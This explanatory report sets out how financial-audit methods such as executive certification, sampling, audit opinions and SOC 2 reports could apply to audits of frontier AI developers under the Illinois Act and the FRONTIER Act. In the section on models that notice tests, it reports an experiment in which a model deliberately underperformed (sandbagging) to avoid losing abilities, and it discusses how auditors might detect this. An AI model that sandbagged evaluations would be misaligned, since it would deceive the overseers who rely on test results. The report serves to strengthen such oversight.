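The chief executive should sign along with the head of safety review, rather than the finance chief, who has little to do with biology tests. In 2002 the SEC estimated that certification would add about five hours to the work on each foreign company's annual report. At that rate, certifying 40 transparency reports separately would take 200 hours a year. A reasonable compromise is for managers to sub-certify each release before it goes out and for the two executives to sign once a year, as under New York's cybersecurity rule.

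> We certify the following for the year ended December 31. We have read the company's 40 transparency reports and the framework in force on each release date. To our knowledge, after questioning the managers listed in the schedule, no report contains a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or omits a fact that readers need to avoid being misled. Staff ran every test the framework required on the exact version released, except for two models. The schedule names those models, describes their later training and gives the results of repeat tests. We are responsible for the controls that bring test results, incidents and staff objections to us. We evaluated those controls as of December 31, and our conclusions, including any material weakness, are in the schedule. We have told the board and the outside auditor about every release without a required review, every use of emergency access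 to the release system, and every attempt to mislead a reviewer. We have read the safety committee's recorded reasons for accepting the remaining risk of each model. The company will keep the evidence for this certificate for at least five years.

Item 2 covers claim (a), the 41% biology score, and has a knowledge qualifier because the executives cannot regrade 1,200 answers themselves. Item 3 has no such qualifier because anyone with the release log can check 40 identifiers in a day. Item 3 would also require the company to correct claim (b). Item 6 replaces claim (c), that the remaining risk is acceptable, with a fact an auditor can confirm.

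The developer could adopt this certificate without a new law. The Illinois ban on false statements would apply to it, but the company would pay any penalty. Making the signers personally liable would require legislation.

### The risk of vaguer disclosure

Executives who fear being sued may prefer statements that nobody can prove false, like the general warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing. Its risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. They include a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends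 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, called for a second prospectus about the risks to everyone other than investors. A general warning of catastrophe protects the company if something goes wrong, but readers can't learn from it which tests a model failed. The filing is weak evidence about certification, though, because section 302 does not apply to it, and a company selling shares has other reasons to sound reassuring.

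Broader evidence suggests the opposite. In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2016) compared the risk-factor disclosures of companies more and less likely to be sued by shareholders. Companies more likely to be sued disclosed more risks, updated the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably. The gap narrowed after the SEC made these disclosures compulsory in 2005. The study concerned company liability, and individuals may be more cautious when their own money is at stake.

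The best reply to the objection is to limit what executives can be vague about, as GAAP does for accounts. An executive who signed a vague framework would be promising almost nothing, so a certification requirement for AI should come with or after a reporting standard. New York's second form also helps, because it gives executives a lawful way to admit a failure.

Developers now publish a good deal that no law requires, and lawyers would probably cut some of it if an executive had to sign for every sentence. Limiting the certificate to what the law requires would reduce how much they cut. Executives might also avoid learning about problems, particularly under a law that punishes only knowing falsehoods. Item 3 is meant to prevent this, because an executive can't sign it without finding out whether the tests took place.

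## Carrying out the independent audit

Even a certificate that executives prepared carefully is the company's own statement about itself, so outsiders also need an independent audit. Financial auditors follow an established sequence of steps, and an AI auditor could follow most of them.

### The steps of a financial audit

Before an audit firm accepts the example developer as a client, it checks that it is independent of the company, that its staff understand the business, and that it has no reason to think the managers are dishonest. It also asks the previous auditor about any disputes with the managers. A dishonest client is a serious problem because an auditor never sees everything and has to take some of management's answers on trust.

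The auditor then works out where the accounts are most likely to be materially wrong, as the PCAOB's *AS 2110* requires. US auditors must presume a risk of fraud in revenue unless they can justify ruling it out. The auditor would therefore spend a lot of time on the annual contracts and very little on the office furniture.

The auditor also has to set a number for materiality. No rule fixes this number, but auditors often start at around 5% of pre-tax profit or up to 1% of revenue. For the example developer, 1% of revenue is $5 million. The auditor sets a lower limit for each type of figure, say $3.75 million for contract revenue, because errors in several places could together exceed $5 million.

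To test a control, the auditor might draw contracts at random and look for evidence that a second employee checked each one. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, gives an example in which the auditor can tolerate a 5% failure rate. Finding no failures in 60 items is enough, because a control that failed 5% of the time would produce that result less than one time in twenty. Two failures would normally be too many. If the record for a chosen item is missing, the auditor ordinarily counts it as a failure, so losing records doesn't help a company pass.

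Good controls reduce the number of figures the auditor has to test directly. Suppose the auditor recomputes the revenue on ten of the 40 contracts like the October one and finds one $900,000 error. Ten is a quarter of the contracts, so the auditor projects an error of $3.6 million across all 40. This is just under the $3.75 million limit, but the PCAOB warns that when a projection is close to the limit, the true error may well exceed it. The auditor would probably test more contracts. They would also want to know whether an employee misread the accounting rule or moved the revenue on purpose.

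To evaluate the results, the auditor lists every known and projected error, asks management to correct the accounts, and judges whether the remaining errors could change a reader's decision. A partner who did not work on the audit reviews the main judgments before the firm signs its report.

### What the four opinions mean

| Opinion | What the auditor states | What a reader can do with it | A version for the example developer |
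|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified, or "clean" | The accounts are fair in all material respects | Rely on the accounts as a whole | The company followed its framework in all material respects |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a stated matter | Rely on the rest and study the exception | It did so except for two releases that staff tested only in an earlier version |
| Adverse | The accounts are not fair | Not rely on them | Staff skipped reviews all year while the company reported that every release had passed |
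| Disclaimer | The auditor expresses no opinion | Treat the accounts as unaudited | The company withheld the test logs |

The PCAOB's *AS 3101* allows an auditor to give a clean opinion only after completing an audit under the PCAOB's standards. Under *AS 3105*, a qualified opinion must include the word "except" or "exception", because phrases such as "subject to" are not "clear or forceful enough". When a client significantly restricts what the auditor can examine, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion rather than qualify it. Otherwise, a company could get a milder report by withholding its worst records.

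Investors in US public companies rarely see a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion or a disclaimer of opinion on annual accounts, because the SEC generally refuses to accept accounts that carry one. A company facing an adverse opinion usually corrects its figures instead, so much of an audit's effect comes before outsiders read it. The state AI laws give auditors no similar power, so a developer could publish a highly critical audit in Illinois and release another model the next day.

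### The audit risk model

An auditor who doesn't examine everything has to accept some chance of being wrong. Audit risk is the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion on accounts that are materially misstated. PCAOB's *AS 1101* divides it into parts:

- Inherent risk is the risk of a material error before taking any controls into account.
- Control risk is the risk that the company's controls will fail to prevent or catch the error in time.
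- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's own tests will miss it as well.

A material error reaches readers under a clean opinion only if it occurs and then gets past both the company and the auditor, so auditors often multiply the three:

> Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of 5%. They assume that an error will occur (an inherent risk of 100%) and judge that the controls would miss it half the time (a control risk of 50%). Then 5% = 100% × 50% × detection risk, so the auditor's tests can have a detection risk of at most 10%. If the controls were useless, the limit would be 5%, and the auditor would have to do more work.

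A PCAOB version of the audit risk model splits detection risk between broad comparisons of figures and detailed tests of individual items. If the target detection risk is 10% and the comparisons would miss a material error 30% of the time, the detailed tests can miss it 33% of the time, because 30% of 33% is about 10%.

The PCAOB presents the model as a planning aid that leaves out some factors, and auditors set the percentages by judgment. An auditor who sets control risk at 50% when it is really 100% doubles the audit risk to 10% without noticing. Multiplying the risks also assumes that they are independent. A dishonest manager may bypass the control and forge the evidence, which raises control risk and detection risk together.

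### How many releases to examine

The auditor can match every release to a signed review, but a signature does not prove that a review took place. Suppose the reviewer signed the form for three of the example developer's releases without doing the work. To find this out, the auditor would have to read the whole file, question the reviewer and repeat some of the tests. That might take several days for each release, so the auditor might examine only some releases this closely.

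If the auditor picks *n* releases at random, they miss the problem only if all three bad releases are among those left out. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

> 1 − [(40 − n) × (39 − n) × (38 − n)] ÷ [40 × 39 × 38]

For a sample of ten releases, the probability is 1 − (30 × 29 × 28) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38), or 59%. The auditor would need to sample 21 releases to pass 90% and 25 to reach 95%.

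The results fit into the audit risk model, because the chance of missing all three is the detection risk. With a 5% target and inherent risk at 100%, the auditor would need these samples:

| Control risk | Detection risk allowed | Releases to examine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 9 |
| 30% | 17% | 18 |
| 50% | 10% | 21 |
| 100% | 5% | 25 |

Sampling saves much less work here than in most financial audits because the example developer has only 40 releases. The PCAOB notes that population size has almost no effect on sample size unless the population is very small. With 4,000 transactions and the same 7.5% failure rate, an auditor would need to examine only 39 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. The developer's auditor has to examine 25 of the 40 releases for the same chance. If a single skipped review matters, the auditor has to examine 36 releases to have a 90% chance of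 finding it.

Under the sampling standard, auditors can avoid this problem by individually examining every item they judge too risky to leave out and sampling the rest. If six of the 40 releases were new, more capable models and 34 were small updates, the auditor could examine all six and sample the updates. The auditor should choose the updates at random from the deployment log and not tell the company in advance which ones were chosen.

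The calculation also assumes that the auditor always recognizes a skipped review, which is optimistic. If they recognize it only 80% of the time, the chance that they find none in a sample of 21 files rises from 10% to 19%. Examining more files would lower that chance, as would sending someone who knows what a competent biology review looks like.

### Retesting the biology score

For claim (a), the 41% score on the 1,200-question biology test, the auditor has to check that the developer tested the right model, that the model gets this score, and that the developer has not left out less favorable results.

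To check that the company is running the version that was tested, the auditor can compare cryptographic hashes of the model in the test record and the model on the company's servers. A hash is a short string computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. It does not detect changes to the instructions, filters or tools around the model, so the auditor should also record those settings and compare the tested system's answers with those that ordinary customers receive. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests developing statistical "signatures" of a model's output for this comparison.

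The auditor then reruns the test under the developer's stated rules, preferably on computers where the developer cannot watch or interfere. The score probably won't be exactly 41%, since many models answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. On a test of this length, two runs could differ by up to about four points by chance. A second score of 44% would support the claim, but 50% would need an explanation.

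The auditor also checks the logs for runs the developer did not report. If the developer ran the test five times and published the lowest score, an auditor who looked only at the published run might confirm it and miss the other four. Comparing the logs with records of computing use would help reveal deleted runs, although the developer keeps both.

AI auditors have an advantage over accountants because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for years, while an accountant can't recount last year's stock after the company has sold it. The Illinois General Assembly did not require developers to keep old models or test logs, so the auditor should ask the developer to keep both when accepting the engagement.

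### Models that change, and models that notice tests

An audit opinion on last year's accounts still applies to that year whatever the company does next, but people reading an AI audit mostly want to know about the model they are using now. If the example developer's auditor finished three months after the end of the year and the company published the report a month later, about 13 new models would have come out in those four months. Krywko adds, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

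*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that each conclusion should name the model version and settings it depends on, and lapse when either changes materially. Auditors would combine periodic reviews with continuous monitoring, as internal auditors can. Deciding which changes are material is difficult, and *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that there is no agreed threshold. If every update counted, the example developer's certificate would last about nine days, but if only a completely new model counted, the developer could remove a safety filter and keep its certificate.

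A more unusual problem is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. In a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered far fewer arithmetic questions correctly after reading a document which indicated that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. Researchers call this kind of deliberate underperformance sandbagging. In a financial audit, employees may behave better while the auditors are present, and companies sometimes make their balance sheets look better for the last day of a quarter, but checking the $300,000 of revenue does not change it.

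Rerunning the biology test might not detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. If the model could really score 65% but sandbagged to 41%, it might do the same for the auditor, and the matching scores would seem to confirm the false result. The auditor could put similar questions into what looks like ordinary work, read the model's reasoning, or train a copy on related questions and see whether its score jumps. None of these would prove that the model was performing at its full ability. Car regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose software recognized laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road, which suggests that AI auditors should examine real use wherever privacy rules allow.

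### The audit clauses in Illinois and Congress

Section 10(d) of the enrolled Illinois Act sets out the audit. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, has a very similar clause in section 4(c).

| | Illinois Act, section 10(d) | FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Developers with more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year | Developers with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years |
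| Starting date | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying, if later | One year after enactment, or 90 days after first qualifying, if later |
| Compliance with what | All of section 10, including the framework, transparency reports and ban on false statements | The developer's own framework |
| Access | All "materials" reasonably necessary | All materials, records, personnel, systems and other information reasonably necessary |
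| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it | The same |

Both require an audit every year by a third party with no financial interest in the developer and experience of working with experts in frontier model safety. The report has to include:

- whether the developer "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommended improvements
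- a detailed assessment of internal controls
- the people who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest
- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

The difference in access could matter a lot. An Illinois auditor has a clear right to see unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act, but the clause does not mention staff or systems. The auditor needs to question a reviewer to find out whether a signed review took place, and needs to use the model to rerun the biology test. A court might read "materials" broadly, but an auditor would do better to get these rights in the contract. Both texts also let the developer restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises, which could make it hard to keep a proper audit file.

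Neither text defines "substantially complied". If the example developer skipped three of 40 reviews, one auditor might call that substantial compliance, while another might not, because the three skipped reviews were for the year's most capable models. Auditors could reduce the confusion by using the four types of opinion from financial audits and stating what they treated as material. A favorable opinion would not protect the developer from a penalty, though, because Illinois can fine a large developer that "fails to comply" with its framework, and that clause omits the word "substantially". The auditor's list of deviations could help the attorney general build a case.

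Illinois requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor but does not set a deadline for the report or specify the period it must cover. The framework and audit requirements take effect on the same day. An auditor who started work in January 2028 would therefore have almost no history of compliance with the framework under Illinois law to examine, although the developer would have published transparency reports throughout 2027. The first audit report covering a full year may not appear until 2029.

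The public and the state both get a redacted version of the auditor's report. Illinois officials can ask for access, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and other protected information. Yet the Act also exempts unredacted audit reports from public-records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected the state to hold some. The federal bill is inconsistent on this point. Its audit clause gives the Under Secretary of Commerce a redacted copy, but its general rule on redactions requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes in redacted form.

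In financial reporting, readers get the auditor's opinion in full. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* relays a Reuters report from October 2026 that both companies had sought to control what independent evaluators published. The companies cited the need to protect confidential information, which is a real concern. But if a company can also remove findings, it can make a bad report look good. An auditor who disagrees with a redaction should be free to say so in the published version, but neither audit clause provides for this.

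### Four levels of assurance

Neither text specifies how confident the auditor must be, though auditors might infer a level from the reference to generally accepted standards or methods. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor gets more access and takes less on trust.

| Level | Confidence | Typical access | Duration | Rough cost |
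|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited | Use of several versions of one system, with its filters on or off, and a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Moderate | Partial access to the internals of key systems, samples of training and test logs, decision records, and interviews across the company | Several months | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | High | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system, process or decision | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
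| AAL-4 | Very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, perhaps those with a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. In January 2026, the authors thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be by the middle of the year. They guessed that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

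An AAL-1 report resembles an accountant's limited review. The auditor might write that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, so an AAL-1 audit would probably not reveal that a reviewer had signed three forms without doing the work. An AAL-2 auditor should have a good chance of discovering this if the sample included one of the three releases. They would repeat some of the company's tests, compare its policies with what staff did, and check that customers were getting the model under audit.

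Even AAL-2 assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. This makes it weaker in that respect than a financial audit, which must give reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement from fraud as well as error. Financial auditors do miss frauds, but they have to consider fraud when they plan their work. The proposal leaves most detection of deliberate concealment to AAL-3. If Illinois auditors took "generally accepted auditing standards" literally, they would need to look for deception in 2028 with methods that may still be experimental.

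The scale also encourages auditors to look at the whole company. A developer usually has research models, versions for particular customers and internal tools as well as its main product, so an auditor who examined only the main product could reach the wrong conclusion about the company. Illinois also covers some of these, because frameworks there must address risks from internal use. The estimated $1 million cost of AAL-2 would be about 0.2% of the example developer's revenue, so cost is a weak justification for choosing AAL-1, although a shortage of qualified auditors may be a better one.

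### Audits and pilots so far

*Frontier AI Auditing* held that auditing in the full sense did not yet exist as of December 2025. It counted METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. It also cited an outside review of OpenAI's safety work before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, and a 2025 exchange in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The exchange showed that rivals could arrange access, but a competitor is hardly an independent auditor. Each exercise covered particular models or a particular report, a much narrower scope than company-wide compliance over a year.

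OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on a pilot that ran evaluations inside secure hardware, so that the developer could keep its model secret and the evaluator could keep its test secret. So far they have used this approach only on small systems that are not in commercial use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a talk on the same approach and reports that outside evaluators often have few resources and little insight into how developers build their models. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage wrote that AVERI planned to run its own audit pilots.

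Larger audit engagements may start soon. The White House commitment that Duball reported in September included independent audits, and the companies' deadlines became public on December 6, 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Their dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January, so they may choose auditors before anyone has settled which controls to audit.

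## Using SOC 2 reports as a template

Several of the largest AI developers already pay accountants to test some of their controls, because business customers want evidence that their data is safe. The accountant's findings go into a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, one of a family of reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) set up in 2011. A SOC 2 report covers technical controls and lists the ones that failed, which makes it a closer model for AI safety than an audit of accounts. But the market for these reports has had serious trouble in 2026.

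### SOC 1, SOC 2 and SOC 3

A SOC 1 report covers a service provider's controls that could affect its customers' accounts. If a payroll processor miscalculates wages, its customers' accounts will be wrong, so their auditors ask for a SOC 1 report on the processor. A SOC 2 report covers security and four related subjects, and goes to customers and others who know the system. A SOC 3 report covers the same subjects for the general public, but gives the auditor's opinion without the tests and their results.

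For a Type 1 SOC 2 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were well designed on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also judges whether they worked throughout a period, often a year. In a Type 1 report on the example developer, the auditor could approve the design of its release block without checking any releases. In a Type 2 report, the auditor would have to address any model released without a review.

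Both types of SOC 2 report give reasonable assurance. The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), which contains the benchmarks for SOC 2 reports, notes that the profession's rules prohibit limited reviews of internal control. A developer therefore can't buy a cheaper SOC 2 report with a weaker opinion.

### The parts of a Type 2 report

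A Type 2 report depends on a written assertion by management that its description of the system meets the AICPA's criteria, that the controls were suitably designed, and that they worked throughout the period (*Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, 2022). For example, the British IT services company ANS opens its report with an assertion covering the year to July 31, 2024 (ANS, 2024). An AI version of SOC 2 would therefore supply the management assessment that the AI audit laws leave out.

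The system description covers what the company runs and what it has promised. The AICPA has nine criteria for the description. Two of them were new in 2018, according to Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019), and require the company to disclose the main commitments it has made to customers and any incident that was caused by failed controls or led to a significant failure to keep a commitment.

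The auditor then gives an opinion on the same three points as management's assertion. This opinion can be clean, qualified or adverse, like an opinion on financial statements.

The last main part is a table of controls, tests and results, in which accountants call each failure an exception. If the example developer's auditor found no review for three of the 40 releases, the row might look like this:

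| Criterion | Control | Auditor's test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC8.1: the company tests and approves changes before making them | The release system refuses any model whose identifier has no signed safety review | Matched all 40 models in the year's deployment log to reviews with the same identifier and an earlier date | 3 exceptions in 40. Engineers used emergency access in April to release three models that had no review |

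Some companies add a section in which management responds to the exceptions, as ANS did. The example developer might write that its only reviewer was on vacation and that it has since appointed a deputy. The auditor gives no opinion on this response.

Readers of a financial audit don't get a table like this. Under section 404, a weakness that the company fixes before year-end can also go unreported, whereas a Type 2 report still lists the three exceptions. They do not automatically lead to a qualified opinion, because other controls may have compensated for them, but a customer who thinks three missed reviews are too many can see the number and disagree. Nobody has settled how to grade failures in AI safety controls, so a count of exceptions is probably more useful than the auditor's grade.

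### Five categories and a scope the company chooses

The AICPA's criteria fall into five categories:

- Security is protection against unauthorized access, disclosure and damage.
- Availability is whether customers can use the system as promised.
- Processing integrity is whether the system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorized.
- Confidentiality is protection of any information the company has agreed to restrict.
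- Privacy is the proper handling of personal information.

In practice, security is the only compulsory category in a SOC 2 report, because its criteria also apply to the other four categories. These common criteria build on the COSO framework for internal control and add requirements on access, system operations, system changes, and risks from disruptions and suppliers.

The criteria mostly describe results and let the company choose its methods and, to a large extent, its targets. The availability category sets no minimum level of performance, so a company that promises to be online 95% of the time can get as good a report as one that promises 99.9%. Many criteria apply only as far as needed "to meet the entity's objectives", which in a SOC 2 report means keeping its commitments to customers and meeting the system's requirements. An AI company whose safety framework sets low standards could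 likewise get as good a report as one whose framework sets high standards.

The company also decides which products the report covers and how to treat subcontractors. The auditor tests a subcontractor's relevant controls under the inclusive method but not under the carve-out method, where the report only identifies the subcontractor's services. If the example developer rented space in a data center and carved out the operator, its report might not cover the locks on the server room. Customers would need the operator's own report, such as Digital Realty's *Independent Service Auditor's Report*, which covers that company's data center services throughout 2023.

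Customers have to operate some controls themselves. xAI's *Security* page, for instance, tells users to keep the keys that give access to its models private and to replace those keys regularly. If a customer posts a key online, a stranger could use the account even if all the developer's controls worked. SOC 2 reports list these customer controls, and a safety report should do the same. If the example developer switched off its biology filter for approved laboratories and relied on each laboratory to vet its staff, readers would need to know that nobody had tested the vetting.

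### What AI developers hold

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI say publicly that they have SOC 2 reports. The first three also hold certificates under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI.

OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists the period and categories covered by its latest SOC 2 report, and *Product compliance status* (2026) and *Security & privacy*, also from OpenAI, list the products covered. Anthropic lists its credentials for commercial products on a support page. Google Cloud publishes a list of services in scope, last updated in July 2026, and its *ISO/IEC 42001* page covers the AI standard.

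| Developer | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Type 2 for July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026, covering the API and business versions of ChatGPT, in every category except processing integrity | API, Codex, and ChatGPT for enterprises, education, healthcare and teachers | Management system for consumer and business products and models |
| Anthropic | Types 1 and 2 for commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API | Commercial products | Commercial products |
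| Google | SOC 1, 2 and 3 for many services, including the Gemini app and Generative AI on Vertex AI | The same two AI services, among others | Google Cloud, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| xAI | Type 2, with details only for customers who sign a confidentiality agreement | Not mentioned on its security page | Not mentioned on its security page |

The boundaries are not always clear. OpenAI's security page lists only the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu for ISO/IEC 27001, while its product page has a longer list. OpenAI also displays a "STAR Level One" badge from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and writes that the alliance's registry has "evaluated" its products, but the badge describes Level One as a self-assessment.

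A SOC 2 report is also not a certificate, as arc42's *SOC 2* explains. Unlike an ISO certificate, a SOC 2 report can contain an adverse opinion, so a customer has to read it to find out how well the company did. xAI calls itself "SOC 2 Type 2 compliant", a common description in the industry, but accountants never use the term "compliance" in these examinations, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*.

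None of these documents covers dangerous capabilities. Even for ISO/IEC 42001, Google's page acknowledges that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

### How much of a safety framework SOC 2 reaches

| Part of a safety framework | Closest SOC 2 criteria | What they leave untested |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights from theft | CC6: limit access to people who need it, and restrict the movement of information | Weights on systems outside the report's scope |
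| Reviewing models before release | CC8.1: test and approve changes | Whether the review would detect a dangerous model |
| Handling incidents | CC7: detect security events, respond and recover | Whether staff would recognize deception by a model as an incident |
| Letting staff raise concerns | CC2.2: communicate internally, for example through a whistleblower line | Whether managers respond well to a concern about a model's safety |
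| Setting danger thresholds | None | Whether 60% on the biology test is the right limit |
| Measuring dangerous capabilities | None | Whether the 41% score is correct and meaningful |

SOC 2 is most useful for protecting model weights, but a report may not cover the right systems. The state laws require a framework to cover the weights of unreleased models, while a SOC 2 report covers a system that serves customers. Carahsoft's *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude*, a reseller's document, describes Anthropic's API as running in a "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment". Before a new model reaches production, its weights are on training and research systems, where a thief could steal them. The report's system description should show customers whether the auditor examined those systems.

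The AICPA's SOC for Cybersecurity report would avoid some of these gaps. It generally covers the whole company's security program, including controls that suppliers operate, and the public can read it. But like a SOC 3 report, it does not contain a table of tests and exceptions. A good report on AI safety would combine the scope of SOC for Cybersecurity with the detail of SOC 2.

A clean SOC 2 opinion would not satisfy the Illinois audit requirement either. According to the AICPA, accountants generally do not use these criteria to report on compliance with laws, because separate attestation rules cover those reports. The Illinois auditor could still use some of the same evidence, such as the access logs and the 40 release records, so the developer would not have to produce everything twice.

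### Adding safety criteria

Companies can add other criteria to a SOC 2 report, an arrangement accountants call "SOC 2+". The company chooses the extra criteria, describes its controls for meeting them and makes an assertion about the result. The auditor tests those controls and gives an opinion on both sets of criteria in one report. For example, a company might add the Cloud Controls Matrix, a list of security controls from the Cloud Security Alliance. AICPA's *Mapping* (2023) compares that list with the trust services criteria, so an auditor can see where one test might cover both.

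The example developer could add two criteria of its own:

1. Staff run every test the framework requires on the exact version released, and keep a record of every run.
2. Every published score matches those records under a stated rule for counting refusals.

The first would add claim (b), that all 40 releases passed the required review, to the scope of the audit, and the second would add claim (a), the 41% biology score. Claim (c), that the remaining risk is acceptable, would stay out of scope because it would still have no agreed measure.

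The auditor would first have to decide whether the company's criteria were suitable. Auditors could skip that step if the AICPA's assurance committee wrote criteria for AI safety controls, because criteria from the AICPA's designated committees count as suitable by definition.

The committee also has a fairly quick way to keep criteria current. Under each criterion it lists "points of focus", examples of what a good control looks like. *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (Colby, 2023) describes how the committee revised these in 2022 without changing the criteria. A rule to test the exact version of a model released could likewise stay the same for years while the advice on how to test changed often. But points of focus are not binding, so a developer could ignore one with or without a good reason.

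### Cheap reports and the Delve allegations

Many companies buy a SOC 2 report only because a customer's contract requires one, so they look for the cheapest. Dozens of software vendors now promise to get them through the process in weeks or even hours. Their tools can save work by collecting evidence from a client's systems. But most of the newer vendors cannot sign the opinion because they are not accounting firms, so some refer clients to networks of mostly small firms that can. In February 2026, members of the AICPA's SOC 2 working group warned in the Journal of Accountancy that some of these firms were signing large numbers of nearly identical reports.

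A month later, an anonymous whistleblower called DeepDelver made much more serious allegations about one vendor, Delve, a start-up that had claimed more than 1,000 customers in January, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. In *Delve*, DeepDelver published leaked reports and accused the company of selling "fake compliance". IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarizes the allegations as being that audit conclusions were written before the periods under audit had ended, and that controls were marked as effective when evidence was missing. Delve denies this and says that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions and that the "pre-filled evidence" consisted of standard templates.

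According to Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning*, 493 of the 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were essentially the same document, down to the grammatical errors. None of the 259 Type 2 reports recorded a security incident, which Cyber Matters considers close to impossible. But a report has to disclose only the more serious incidents, and a small start-up could easily go a year without one. The identical text is harder to explain, because although auditors use standard wording for their opinions, hundreds of different companies should not have the same risks and tests.

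Accountants from outside a firm check its SOC 2 files under the profession's peer review system. The PCAOB does not inspect this work. In May the AICPA told peer reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm's timelines look unreasonable, for example, they should often pick about five files from different partners and compare them. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that if a firm repeats the same risk assessments, sample sizes and tests from client to client, the reviewer will probably find that the work does not meet professional standards. The firm may then have to change its quality system or pay an outsider to check its finished work. The AICPA has also considered a "SOC Quality Center" to recognize good firms.

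In December 2026, the AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* page still carried a notice that the institute was looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. The AICPA can discipline its own members but must refer unlicensed firms to state boards of accountancy and other authorities.

Restricted circulation probably made the problem harder to notice. Only people with some knowledge of the system are supposed to receive a SOC 2 report, so each customer usually sees one report at a time and has nothing to compare it with. Outsiders were able to compare 494 reports only after a leak. Illinois will require developers to publish their audit reports with redactions, which should make copied work much easier to spot, as long as developers don't redact the tests and exceptions.

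## Judging whether a developer's safety plan is good enough

An auditor's clean opinion on a company's accounts or controls does not mean that the business is sound. Silicon Valley Bank failed two weeks after its auditor signed a clean opinion.

### A clean opinion on a failing bank

The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value when rates rose in 2022. Under GAAP, a bank that intends and is able to hold a bond until it matures reports it on the balance sheet at roughly what the bank paid. The bank therefore reported these bonds at $91 billion and disclosed that they were worth only $76 billion. The $15 billion difference was nearly as large as the bank's equity of about $16 billion.

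KPMG signed its clean opinion on Silicon Valley Bank's financial statements on February 24, 2023. On March 8 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10. People still argue about whether KPMG should have raised more questions. But the bank could have failed even if every figure was right, because GAAP covers how a bank reports its bonds and doesn't limit how many it can buy.

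A compliance audit of an AI developer has the same limit. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a weak framework a week before someone used one of the developer's models to make a weapon.

### Financial opinions that look ahead

Accountants do make one judgment about the future. A company's managers must assess whether it will probably be unable to pay debts that fall due within a year after it issues its accounts. If so, there is "substantial doubt" that it can continue as a going concern. The auditor evaluates this separately, looking up to a year past the date of the accounts. The evidence is mostly cash forecasts, loan repayment dates and the managers' plans for raising money. If the example developer had $100 million in cash and a $200 million loan due in six months, the auditor would want to see a signed agreement to refinance the loan.

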